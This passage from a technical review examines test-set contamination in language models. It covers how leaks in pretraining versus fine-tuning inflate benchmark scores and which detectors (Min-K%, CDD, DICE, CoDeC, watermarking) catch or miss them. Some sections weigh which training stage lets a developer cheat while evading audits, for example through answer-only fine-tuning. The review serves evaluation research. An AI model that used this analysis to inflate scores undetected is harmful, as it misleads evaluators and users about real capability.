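Raising the per-token probability from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the loss but does not visibly change the score, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 changes the loss by less than 0.01 but greatly increases the score. Contamination can therefore clearly affect the probabilities while accuracy looks normal, so the Qwen and Gemma base models could have retained some memory of the benchmark despite their near-zero gaps.

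Clean post-training could then turn that memory into a higher score. Suppose the contaminated version assigns a probability of 0.40 to the right answer and 0.45 to a wrong one, while the clean version assigns them 0.20 and 0.60. If both versions always choose the more probable answer, both are wrong. Training on similar problems might shift 0.10 from the wrong answer to the right one in both versions, after which only the contaminated version would answer correctly. None of these studies has shown that this happens, but it would explain how the gap can open without a new leak.

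Fresh web text weakened the effect of the test copies in Schaeffer's models. These runs used no weight decay, so gradual shrinking of old updates cannot have been the cause. The new text must have changed the parameters in other ways or reduced the benefit of memorising the test.

Fine-tuning on MATH's training problems raised test accuracy for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test set in pretraining and lowered it for those that had seen more. Schaeffer's group suggest that a drop may be a good sign, because it can mean that the model is losing memorised answers. The model could also be forgetting a skill, so the drop is evidence of lost memorisation only if accuracy on fresh problems does not fall too.

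### Reconciling the results

Kocyigit and Yildirim compared a contaminated model with a clean one after the same post-training, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues measured whether fine-tuning raised or lowered a given model's score. A heavily contaminated model can lose much of its score in fine-tuning and still be far ahead of a clean one. Fine-tuning can also improve a lightly contaminated model because it gives the model practice on similar problems, as it would for a clean model. The benefit of fine-tuning below ten copies is therefore not evidence that leaked answers came back.

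Yang and colleagues measured both. They put test pairs for translating Java code into C# into the pretraining data of a GPT-2 model with 150 million parameters, then compared it with a clean model. The results below use CodeBLEU, which measures how closely a model's code matches the reference answer.

| | CodeBLEU before fine-tuning | CodeBLEU after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated model | 41.5 | 34.0 |
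| Clean model | 10.0 | 34.0 |

Fine-tuning made the contaminated model worse, as it did for Schaeffer's heavily contaminated models. It also closed a gap of more than 30 points, whereas a gap opened in the Qwen and Gemma models.

The amount of fine-tuning may explain that difference. Yang's team trained for 50 passes over about 10,000 translation examples. Kocyigit and Yildirim's reinforcement learning run made one pass over about 7,500 GSM8K training questions, and their fine-tuning used a similar number of updates. When Yang's team cut fine-tuning to 500 examples, the contaminated models generally kept a significant lead for up to five passes and lost it with further training. A short run may teach the model to use what it memorized in pretraining, while a long one may overwrite that material or teach the clean model enough to catch up.

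The test set's share of the training data also differed. If a GSM8K question with its solution takes about 200 tokens, five copies of the test set make up 0.005% of 25 billion tokens. If a MATH problem takes 300, ten copies make up about 0.2% of a Chinchilla-optimal run for Schaeffer's largest model, which is about 40 times as large a share. *The Contamination Paradox* would predict very different effects at those two levels. Five early copies probably left little memorised wording for fine-tuning to overwrite.

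The models also differed in what they could do without the leak. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 could already solve many GSM8K questions after their long pretraining, so even a faint memory might be enough for them to get a few more borderline questions right. Schaeffer's models were too small to solve MATH problems and had to recite the solutions almost completely. Kocyigit and Yildirim also used a low, fixed learning rate in continued pretraining, which may have kept the next 23 billion tokens from erasing the memory. Any of these differences could matter, and separating them would require varying the dose and the length of fine-tuning in the same models.

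### Evidence that lost memories remain in the parameters

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, tracked how well the open model Pythia-1B remembered text it had apparently seen only once. They gave the model 32 tokens of a passage, let it write the next 64, and counted the edits needed to turn its output into the original. They repeated this every 3,000 training steps. Recall of individual passages went up and down, with no overall decline. Some passages that the model could not reproduce at step 10,000 were reproducible again by step 19,000. Adding random noise to the parameters could also bring passages back, which is hard to explain if the model had lost them completely.

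The evidence that the model had not seen the passages again is weaker. The researchers looked for repeats by searching for shared strings of at least 30 tokens, which can miss similar text. One example is an automatic message from a chat channel for users of the Ubuntu operating system. At step 19,000 the model's version contained phrases that were not in the original, so it may have learned a different wording from other chat logs. Persistent passages were also a small minority, since the model could not reproduce most of the passages at either of the first two points tested.

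Fine-tuning does make some memorised text harder to recover. The 2025 paper *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* reports that, after three passes of fine-tuning StarCoder2, a family of open code models, researchers could no longer extract about 30% of the pretraining samples they had extracted before. For the three-billion-parameter model, the share of software licences they could extract fell from 69% to 6%, while samples that mainly held data survived best. Most of the loss came in the first pass. Extraction from that model then rose slightly, from 8.7% of samples to 10%, and stayed there. Unlike in Yang's experiment, longer fine-tuning did not keep erasing more, although verbatim recall of unrelated code is a different measure from success on the task being trained.

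### Random rewards and Qwen's mathematics scores

A much larger effect appeared when researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards, which contain no information about the right answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable rewards, reports that accuracy on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH test problems, rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones. Given the first 60% of each problem, the same model could complete 54.6% of the problems from memory, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Contamination from before the reinforcement learning is an obvious possible explanation for the gain from random rewards.

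*Reasoning or Memorization?* tested this with newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random or incorrect ones produced little or none. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* found only a marginal gain on LiveMathBench, another set of mathematics problems. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests it had learned to present its answers better.

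The gains may have other explanations. The training algorithm limits how far one update can change a probability, and this limit may strengthen the model's existing tendency to reason in code. Some researchers attribute the gains to the model's general strength, since the gains also occur in some models outside the Qwen family. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open. If memorised answers account for even half of the 21.4 points, post-training can recover far more than the 2 to 4 points found with five copies, at least in a model that has already memorised so much of the test.

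### Whether contamination in pretraining is wasted

The argument that contamination enters at fine-tuning depends on later training removing most of what a pretraining leak adds to the score. A normal score from the base model does not establish that. Five copies of the leaked test data seen early in a long pretraining run may still raise the score by a few points after clean post-training, although the evidence comes from four small models. In small code models, long fine-tuning on the same task removed a much larger advantage, so a leak can also end up adding nothing to the score.

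Adding test data during pretraining is therefore an unreliable way to cheat. A developer would have to guess how much of the advantage would return, which seems to depend on the number of copies, the kind and length of post-training, and perhaps the random seed. Test data in the fine-tuning set does not have to persist through pretraining.

Fine-tuning can bring back the advantage from accidental contamination in pretraining, so developers who check only the base model could miss a leak that affects the model they release. They could also blame fine-tuning for contamination that came from pretraining. Anyone who tested Kocyigit and Yildirim's contaminated models without knowing what was in the training data would have found normal scores before fine-tuning and higher ones on GSM8K afterwards, with no matching gain on GSMPlus. They would naturally have concluded that test questions had entered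 the fine-tuning data, which was clean.

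## Whether detectors can see contamination from fine-tuning

Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, so they look for signs of contamination in the model itself. The argument that fine-tuning is the better place to cheat holds only if their detectors miss answer-only training. Whether a detector misses it depends on whether the detector examines the question, the answer or the model's internal values.

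### What each kind of detector measures

Several detectors measure how probable the model finds the text of a question. Min-K%, the best known, uses only the tokens the model expected least, because unfamiliar text usually contains a few very surprising words:

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x_i \in E} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the text and $E$ is the K% of its tokens with the lowest probabilities. For the 28-token scarf question and K = 20, the average covers the five or six least probable tokens. A value close to zero suggests that the model trained on the text. LogProber belongs to the same family. Training only on answers should leave little signal here, since it doesn't directly raise the probability of the question's words. Adding the answer to the text hardly helps Min-K%, because a memorised answer has highly probable tokens, which the average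 leaves out.

The canonical order test compares the probability a model assigns to a benchmark's questions in their published order with the probability it assigns to shuffled versions. If the published order consistently gets a higher probability, the model has probably trained on the benchmark file. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, notes that this test cannot detect paraphrases, files in a different format or questions that entered one at a time. Fine-tuning data is normally shuffled, so answer-only training should leave no signal unless the developer packs neighbouring questions into one training example.

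Completion tests give the model the start of a question and compare its continuation with the original. In a related quiz, the model must pick the benchmark question from among versions with some words replaced by synonyms. Both depend on memory of the wording, which answer-only training does not teach. The quiz can also give false alarms. Samuel and colleagues point out that the altered versions often read less naturally, so a model may pick the original without having memorised it.

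CDD (contamination detection via output distribution) looks at the answers instead. It asks the model the same question many times and measures how many of the responses nearly match its most probable one. With 50 responses, the score is

$$\text{Peak} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{s=1}^{50} \mathbf{1}\left[d(a_s, a_0) \le \alpha \ell\right]$$

where $a_0$ is the response the model gives when it always picks the most probable token, $a_s$ is one of the 50 random responses, $d$ is the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, and $\ell$ is the response length. The bracket counts as 1 if the two are close enough and 0 otherwise. Answer-only training should raise this score. So should real ability, because a model that can work out an answer also gives it consistently.

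Other detectors read the model's internal values. Answer-only training has to change how the model processes the question for it to predict the answer, so the training could leave a signal in these values even if the question's words remain improbable. Braun advises reading the values before the answer begins, because otherwise the detector may only measure whether the model can solve the question, which is what contamination is supposed to explain.

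### A fine-tuned model with known contamination

Samuel and colleagues tested five detectors on a model they had contaminated themselves. They fine-tuned the chat version of LLaMA-2-70B for three passes on fixed portions of six benchmarks: MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks), ARC-Challenge, DROP (reading comprehension), HumanEval and GSM8K. They kept the questions but replaced each answer with a step-by-step solution written by LLaMA-2-70B. Each training example contained four consecutive questions, which preserved part of the original order. For ARC-Challenge, DROP and GSM8K, they trained only on part of the training split, so the test splits served as clean comparisons.

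The detectors were Min-K%, the canonical order test, a completion test, the synonym quiz and a new quiz in which the model picks the question that comes next in the benchmark file. None of them tracked the share of each benchmark that the model had trained on:

- **Synonym quiz:** accuracy on the contaminated GSM8K split fell from 60% to 37%, although memorisation should have raised it. It rose by at most five points on any other contaminated split.
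- **Next-question quiz:** chance is 25%. The largest rise, from 21% to 36%, was on the clean ARC-Challenge split.
- **Completion:** after fine-tuning, the model did not complete a single question closely enough to count as a match. Before fine-tuning, it had four near matches on HumanEval.
- **Canonical order:** only the contaminated DROP split gave a p-value below 0.05 afterwards, at 0.01. It had already been at 0.07 before training.

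The researchers ran weak versions of some of the tests. The completion test used only ten questions per split, and the order test used 100 questions and 25 shuffles because computing resources were limited. If the researchers sampled questions from the whole GSM8K training split, only about a quarter of the sample would have been in the training data, which would further weaken any signal.

Samuel and colleagues were surprised that every Min-K% value fell after fine-tuning. They had expected values to rise on contaminated data, because they took a high value as a sign that the model had seen the text.

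| Split | Share trained on | Min-K% value before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU test | 100% | 7.40 | 5.46 | 1.94 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 100% | 8.40 | 4.47 | 3.93 |
| ARC-Challenge train | 50% | 7.72 | 5.94 | 1.78 |
| ARC-Challenge test | 0% | 7.72 | 5.99 | 1.73 |
| DROP train | 50% | 6.04 | 4.28 | 1.76 |
| DROP test | 0% | 5.50 | 4.07 | 1.43 |
| HumanEval test | 25% | 6.88 | 5.16 | 1.72 |
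| GSM8K train | 25% | 7.87 | 6.12 | 1.75 |
| GSM8K test | 0% | 7.88 | 6.23 | 1.65 |

The table supports a different reading from the paper's. A log-probability cannot be above zero, so the positive values are probably log-probabilities with the sign reversed. In that case, a fall means the text became more probable, as expected after training on it. On the contaminated ARC-Challenge split, the typical probability of the least expected tokens would have risen from about 1 in 2,250 to 1 in 380.

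Even on this reading, Min-K% fails to separate seen from unseen questions. The score fell by 1.78 on the contaminated ARC-Challenge split and by 1.73 on the clean one, apparently because fine-tuning made all text of this kind more predictable. The fall was slightly larger on the contaminated split in all three pairs, by 0.05, 0.33 and 0.10. Each average has a standard error of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, so only the 0.33 difference, on DROP, might be a real signal. The score fell twice as much on BIG-Bench Hard as on any other benchmark, but MMLU was also fully contaminated and showed no comparable fall.

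Samuel and colleagues expect contamination from fine-tuning to be harder to detect because there are fewer exposures and the answers are rewritten, but their experiment tests neither reason. Testing the first would require models with different numbers of exposures, and testing the second would require a model trained on the original answers. The experiment also had no pretraining condition. Rewritten answers cannot explain why the question-based tests failed, because the questions were unchanged.

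The training may have changed the model too little for the contamination to be detectable. The learning rate was 0.000008, and the model saw each leaked question three times. At a similar learning rate of 0.000005, LogProber missed most contaminated questions even after hundreds of exposures, although that experiment trained only a small set of added parameters, so the learning rates are not directly comparable. The published results also do not show whether the leak raised the model's scores. If it didn't, the detectors missed contamination that would not have helped a developer cheat.

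### LogProber against CDD

Yax and colleagues also compared LogProber with the answer-based CDD on their Qwen2.5 model, contaminated with 100 MMLU test questions. They repeated the experiment with BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems. In both experiments, they held out another 100 questions from the same benchmark. The table gives the share of questions each detector correctly classified as seen or unseen.

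| Learning rate | LogProber, MMLU | CDD, MMLU | LogProber, BigCodeBench | CDD, BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 63% |
| 0.00005 | 98% | 50% | 99% | 68% |
| 0.000005 | 57% | 50% | 50% | 76% |

CDD flagged every MMLU question, seen or unseen, and did the same with a model that had not trained on any of them. Yax and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's confidence on MMLU, but their settings alone would have produced the same result. They cut each response to one letter, and CDD flags a question if more than 1% of the responses match the most probable one, so a single match in 50 is enough. Even a model that chose at random among four options would almost certainly produce a match.

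CDD did better on code, where responses are long and rarely match by chance, but it still flagged over 40% of the unseen problems at every learning rate. LogProber was nearly perfect at the two higher rates and close to useless at the lowest.

The experiment covered only question-and-answer training. Yax and colleagues expect CDD to do much better than LogProber after answer-only training, but they did not run that comparison. They suggest using both kinds of test and interpreting the results together:

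| Question-based test | Answer-based test | Explanations that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Training on question and answer, or training on the question alone by a model that is confident of the answer |
| Positive | Negative | Training on the question alone |
| Negative | Positive | Answer-only training, or a clean model that is confident of the answer |
| Negative | Negative | Probably no contamination |

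The third row matters most for fine-tuning, but an auditor cannot use it to distinguish cheating from ability. It can also lead to the wrong conclusion about the kind of training. On BigCodeBench at the lowest learning rate, LogProber flagged 1% of the contaminated problems and CDD flagged 97%. An auditor would have concluded that the model was confident or had trained only on the answers, but it had trained on both questions and answers.

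### Internal states and reworded questions

DICE, a detector that Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DICE*, designed specifically for fine-tuning, works in three steps:

1. Fine-tune one copy of a base model on data that includes test questions and another copy on clean data.
2. Run both copies on the test questions and find the layer where their internal values for the last token differ most.
3. Train a small neural network to tell from the values in that layer whether a model is contaminated.

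The team split the GSM8K test set into two halves. They trained one LLaMA2-7B model on the first half and another on a version of that half reworded by GPT-4. The table gives each detector's AUROC, in percent, for distinguishing these models from one fine-tuned only on general instructions.

| Trained on | Detector | First half, original | First half, reworded | Second half, never seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
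| Original questions | Perplexity | 57.7 | 21.8 | 40.1 |
| | Min-K% | 91.7 | 14.7 | 56.8 |
| | DICE | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Reworded questions | Perplexity | 20.2 | 62.9 | 23.3 |
| | Min-K% | 34.3 | 93.8 | 13.6 |
| | DICE | 99.5 | 99.6 | 99.5 |

Perplexity measures how unlikely the whole text is under the model. Min-K% worked well whenever the test wording matched the training wording but failed when it differed, so probability-based detectors can detect some contamination from fine-tuning. A score of 14.7 is far below chance, which means the contaminated model usually assigned the reworded questions lower probability than the clean model did. An auditor who followed the usual rule would have cleared the contaminated model.

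DICE was almost perfect in every case, even on the second half of the test set, which neither model had trained on. It therefore detects that a model has trained on data like GSM8K but doesn't identify which questions were in that data. DICE might well flag a model that a developer had legitimately fine-tuned on GSM8K's official training split. To distinguish such a model from a contaminated one, an auditor would have to train the classifier with models of this kind as clean examples.

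DICE also depends on good comparison models, which the auditor makes by using the base model's weights to produce contaminated and clean copies. The classifier learns from that model's internal values. Tu and colleagues applied DICE to five LLaMA2-7B models that other organisations had fine-tuned, and its predictions rose with the models' scores. Nobody had established which of the five were contaminated, so the correlation could reflect either contamination or legitimate training on mathematics.

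### The case that pretraining contamination is harder to see

Mathis (2025), in *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks*, a thesis at TU Wien, points in the opposite direction. Mathis collected 50 mathematics problems from OpenWebMath, a public pretraining corpus, and matched them with 50 problems that were not in it. The new problems came from German textbooks that were not online, were published after the models' training, or were written by Mathis. Four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters had trained on OpenWebMath, so this contamination arose naturally.

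The detectors included Min-K%, CDD, a completion test and a method similar to LogProber. Mathis tuned the detectors' thresholds on 70 of the problems and tested the detectors on the other 30, using all four models. Min-K% did best, classifying 56% correctly, but its 95% confidence interval of 48% to 64% includes chance. CDD classified 48% correctly. Combining the detectors by majority vote did not help.

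Mathis suggests that the detectors failed because natural contamination is subtle, compared with the "more obvious contamination introduced through fine-tuning" in earlier experiments. This is a hypothesis, since Mathis did not contaminate any models by fine-tuning. The earlier experiments also tended to use many copies of each question (Yax and colleagues used 100), and a single copy in fine-tuning might be as hard to detect as natural contamination. The missed contamination did not help the models much either, as they solved 28% of the seen problems and 20% of the new ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

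Research on membership inference, the task of telling whether a particular text was in a model's training data, supports the first half of Mathis's hypothesis. Braun summarises an evaluation of the Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, in which such methods did barely better than chance on pretraining data. According to the evaluation, this is because the models saw a huge corpus only about once, and because near-duplicates blur the line between seen and unseen text. This weakens Samuel's argument that pretraining contamination is easier to detect because models see each passage repeatedly.

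Differences in topic and style may also explain many of the better results for pretraining data, because researchers often treated older text as seen and newer text as unseen. Braun cites work in which a classifier with no access to the language model could tell the two apart. In a fairer test, where contaminated and clean questions came from the same dataset, a detector based on internal values had AUROCs of only 54.0% for questions that appeared once in training and 51.9% for those that appeared twice.

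Braun's own detector found no contamination in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated during pretraining. One result initially looked significant (p = 0.0075), but the p-value rose to 0.0745 after Braun allowed for uncertainty in a correction the method applies. DICE did much better, but it had contaminated and clean copies of the same base model, which shows how much access to a base model can help.

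A question can be probable because the model memorised it or because it is written in ordinary words. An auditor who has both the base model and the final model can largely remove the second possibility by subtracting one log-probability from the other:

$$R(x) = \log p_{\text{final}}(x) - \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

The same subtraction works for an answer given its question, so it is useful for answer-only training. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.9 on the benchmark, so $R$ is 2.2, and from 0.1 to 0.6 on new questions of the same kind, so $R$ is 1.8. Most of the change on the benchmark is general improvement, and only the difference of 0.4 suggests memorisation. The new questions have to match the benchmark closely in difficulty, or that difference could come from the questions instead.

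This comparison also helps identify the stage at which contamination entered. Contamination from pretraining affects both the base and final models, so the subtraction tends to cancel it, while contamination from fine-tuning affects only the final model. The separation is imperfect because later training can bring out answers that the base model had memorised but not shown. Many commercial developers also never release the base model, so outsiders cannot make the comparison.

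### Detectors for post-trained models

More recent detectors often test a whole dataset at once, which lets them combine many weak signals. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoDeC, which measures how the probability a model assigns to one example changes when another from the same dataset is placed before it. The extra example usually raises the probability if the dataset is unfamiliar to the model, but it adds little if the dataset is familiar and can disrupt memorised text. CoDeC's score is the share of examples that become less probable.

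The CoDeC team fine-tuned four models on some datasets they had seen before and some they had not, and the CoDeC scores rose above 90% every time. But after a model was trained on part of MMLU, its CoDeC scores were also high on MMLU questions it had never seen. Like DICE, CoDeC can show that a model trained on data like a benchmark's without showing that it trained on the test questions.

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested CoDeC, LLM Dataset Inference and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference on 25 models whose training data was at least partly known. LLM Dataset Inference calculates several probability measures for the suspect questions and for comparison questions the model is known not to have seen, then tests whether the two sets differ. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference does the same with comparison text generated by another model. Across all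 the tests, 201 of 335 results were correct.

| Method | The Pile (pretraining) | OLMo 2 benchmarks | Medical questions | Polish post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 | 18 of 28 | 47 of 66 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 | Not tested | Not tested |
| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 | 11 of 28 | 35 of 66 |

LLM Dataset Inference was right 88% of the time on pretraining data and 69% of the time on the other three groups. Contamination from fine-tuning may be harder to detect, but other differences between the datasets could also explain the gap. The Pile's training and test texts come from the same sources, while the two splits of a benchmark may differ in difficulty or style. The medical and Polish datasets were also often small.

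OLMo 2's developers used GSM8K's training split in post-training, but not the training splits of MMLU or DROP. LLM Dataset Inference flagged all three splits in every version of the model, so its correct result on GSM8K is no evidence that it detected any training. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference has the most correct results in that column, but 12 of its 13 came from not flagging data that the model had never seen. It missed the GSM8K training split in two of the three models.

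*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) distinguishes invalid audits from underpowered ones. In an invalid audit, the comparison questions differ from the suspect ones for reasons unrelated to training, which can produce false alarms. In an underpowered audit, the comparison is sound but the sample is too small, so a negative result is little evidence against contamination. Samuel's ten-question completion test looks underpowered, while LLM Dataset Inference on DROP looks invalid.

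Zarzecki and colleagues found that CoDeC's average scores for the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models were highest on pretraining sources, lower on post-training datasets and lowest on benchmarks used only for evaluation. This is weak evidence that post-training data is harder to detect than pretraining data. But the scores overlapped too much to show whether any particular dataset was in the training data.

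CDD does not detect contamination from reinforcement learning either. Its average AUROCs were 51% and 50% for the two main models in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*. That paper's own detector compares two solutions to the same problem and needs only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each step. On AIME 2025, it had an AUROC of 70.2% with the top three tokens and 71.6% with the top 50. The test could therefore work through commercial services that reveal a few probabilities per token. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the standard error on the 70.2% result is about nine points.

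*LaRA* uses a model's internal values to detect contamination. It found that after reinforcement learning on test questions, small changes to a question caused larger changes inside the model, and the internal values varied less in direction. The method needs access to the weights, so it cannot be used on a model available only through a company's service.

### Watermarks and the limits of an audit

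Benchmark creators can make contamination easier to detect by watermarking the questions before publication. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) had a language model reword each question with a slight preference for words from a secret list. A model trained on the questions picks up some of this preference, so the benchmark's creator can test a suspect model by running it on the questions and counting how many of its next-token predictions are on the list. In one-billion-parameter models contaminated during pretraining, the test gave a p-value below 0.001 when the contamination raised the ARC-Easy score by five points.

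The watermark is in the question, so a developer who masks questions in fine-tuning would not train on the watermark directly. Earlier work by some of the same researchers detected fine-tuning on watermarked pairs of questions and answers, but benchmark answers are often a single letter or number, which is too short to carry a watermark.

An answer-only leak is therefore hardest to prove when the auditor has the least access. With more access, the auditor can rule out more of the innocent explanations:

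| What the auditor has | What the auditor can conclude | What remains uncertain after answer-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Long verbatim completions of a question are good evidence that it was in the training data, but not of the stage. | Repeated identical answers may come from memorisation or ability. |
| Token probabilities | Unusually probable wording, or a preference for the published order, suggests training on the questions. | Question-based tests will probably miss it, and a negative result does not clear the model. |
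| The final model's weights | Internal values may show that the model handles the benchmark unusually. | Without comparison models, the auditor cannot easily tell a leak from legitimate practice. |
| The base model's weights as well | A change that is larger on the benchmark than on matched new questions suggests a leak after the base model. | The new questions may be harder, or fine-tuning may have brought out answers memorised earlier. |
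| Training data from every stage | A match shows which questions leaked and at which stage. | Copies reworded enough to escape the search, and leaks through a teacher model. |

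## How much contamination at each stage raises scores

One premise of the argument for fine-tuning is that each copy of a test question raises the score more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. To test this, researchers have to separate the effect of memorising answers from the effect of practice, because a model that trains on test questions may simply get better at that kind of question.

### How to calculate score inflation

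The cleanest method is to split a benchmark at random and train a model on one half. Researchers then compare it with a clean model, which had similar training without the test questions. Score inflation is the gain on the seen half minus the gain on the unseen half:

$$\text{inflation} = \big[A_{\text{leak}}(\text{seen}) - A_{\text{clean}}(\text{seen})\big] - \big[A_{\text{leak}}(\text{unseen}) - A_{\text{clean}}(\text{unseen})\big]$$

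Here $A$ is accuracy. The first bracket is the raw gain, which includes anything the model learned from the leaked questions that would also help with new ones, such as how to lay out an answer. The second bracket estimates how much of the gain comes from such learning. Using a clean model also corrects for any difference in difficulty between the halves.

Tu and colleagues, who developed the DICE detector, published the scores needed for this calculation. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on 25,000 examples. The clean model's examples all came from OpenOrca, a set of general instructions with responses. For the other models, they replaced some of the OpenOrca examples with one or five copies of half the GSM8K test set (657 questions).

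| Test questions in the training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Gain on seen | Gain on unseen | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 5.6% | | | |
| One copy | 26.9% | 18.1% | 22.5 | 12.5 | 10.0 |
| Five copies | 94.1% | 15.7% | 89.7 | 10.1 | 79.6 |
| One copy, reworded | 16.4% | 14.3% | 12.0 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| Five copies, reworded | 29.7% | 30.4% | 25.3 | 24.8 | 0.5 |

After training on one copy, the model gained 22.5 points on the questions it had seen and 12.5 on those it had not, so more than half of the raw gain came from practice. Part of that practice may have been learning to write out a solution at all, since the clean model got only about 5% right. With five copies, the model answered nearly all the seen questions correctly but did no better on the unseen ones than after one copy, so almost all of the gain was inflation.

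Comparing the two halves only after training gives gaps of 8.8 and 78.4 points. Both are 1.2 points too low, because the clean model scored that much lower on the half that later leaked.

Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, gave similar results, with inflation of 7.6 points for one copy and 80.8 for five. The 95% interval around LLaMA2-7B's 10.0-point figure extends about 5 points either way, so even the effect of one copy is unlikely to be chance. Tu and colleagues do not state how many passes the models made over the data, so "one copy" could mean several exposures.

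Tu and colleagues also tested the models on five other sets of mathematics problems. LLaMA2-7B's average there was 27.2% after clean fine-tuning, 32.6% after one copy of the GSM8K questions and 26.1% after five. They conclude that contamination does not improve general reasoning. The five-copy result fits that conclusion better than the one-copy result, a gain of 5.4 points (6.7 for Phi-2). Training once on several hundred solved problems may improve a model's mathematical ability, and further repetition may undo the improvement. The gain was also uneven, reaching 10.5 points on MAWPS, a set of school word problems, while the score on MATH fell by a point.

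The formula can miss gains from reworded copies because it measures only the advantage on the questions that leaked, and a reworded leak can help just as much with the rest of the benchmark. Five reworded copies raised the score on both halves by about 25 points, so the calculated inflation is close to zero. A developer who trained on reworded test questions and published the result would still be reporting a 25-point gain from a leak.

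Researchers disagree on whether to count that wider benefit. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, treat it as generalisation that needs no correction. They use pairs of Hubble models that differ only in whether the developers inserted test questions, and take the clean model's score as the true one. In their simulations, 30% of a test set has leaked, so an inflation of 40 points on those questions would raise the published score by 12 points.

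Outside such experiments, a developer rarely has an otherwise identical, uncontaminated model to compare with. Wei's group propose that developers deliberately add a few test questions to the training data at known rates to learn what memorisation looks like in their own model. Ten inserted questions were enough to calibrate the group's simpler predictors of memorisation. Removing the memorised questions can still leave the score too high if the leaked questions were the hard ones, because the remaining questions are easier than the full test.

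### Exact copies and semantic duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model on half of each of three benchmarks: MuSR (reasoning about short stories), ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles) and MBPP. Some runs used the exact questions, and others used semantic duplicates that the researchers generated. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning for the answers. The researchers also tested each model on a control benchmark from a related field: TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP.

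| Benchmark | Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Inflation (points) | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | 66.0% | 66.0% | | 28.3% |
| | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 0.6 | 27.7% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 87.5% | 87.9% | −0.4 | 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | None | 36.9% | 36.9% | | 50.1% |
| | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 5.0 | 49.5% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 39.2% | 36.2% | 3.0 | 49.3% |
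| MBPP | None | 46.4% | 46.4% | | 55.3% |
| | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 14.2 | 49.2% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 1.5 | 67.0% |

The paper gives one starting score per benchmark, so these inflation figures are accurate only if the two halves were equally hard. Where the researchers tried several kinds of semantic duplicate, the table shows the kind that raised scores most.

On MuSR, the score rose by more than 20 points with almost no inflation. For the unseen half, the training data was other MuSR problems with a stronger model's reasoning, so practice on such problems was enough to produce the whole gain. Spiesberger's group call this shallow generalisation because the gain did not extend to TrueDetective. But Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so it may have been too hard to show any improvement.

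They also fine-tuned the model on the existing training examples that most resembled MuSR, and its score barely changed. They take this as evidence that topical similarity alone does not explain the gain. However, a manual search of the same data had found nothing like a MuSR problem, so this run did not really train the model on the task.

The clearest sign of memorisation was on MBPP, where exact copies raised the score by 16.6 points on the seen half and by 2.4 on the unseen half. Semantic duplicates helped less than exact copies on the seen half and more on the unseen half. They also raised HumanEval by almost 12 points, so they apparently taught the model some programming. On ZebraLogic, only exact copies clearly helped, and combining three kinds of alteration lowered accuracy on both halves by more than 8 points. The ZebraLogic comparison is less reliable because many of the "unseen"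 puzzles were already in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data.

In a second experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues tried to match the rate at which semantic duplicates occur in real training data. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP question. They then fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 examples each, including four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes, these models led clean ones by the following margins:

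| Model | Lead on seen questions (points) | Lead on unseen questions (points) | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 | 3.9 |

The paper's main result is that models trained on the duplicates led the clean versions by 10 to 11 points on unseen questions. This is a real effect of the duplicates on the benchmark score, but the inflation formula subtracts it. The lead is also fragile for Olmo 3. Its two versions did equally well on unseen questions after five passes, and much of the gap at ten passes came from the clean version dropping from 57.4% to 51.0%. The Qwen models trained on the duplicates already had a significant lead after five passes.

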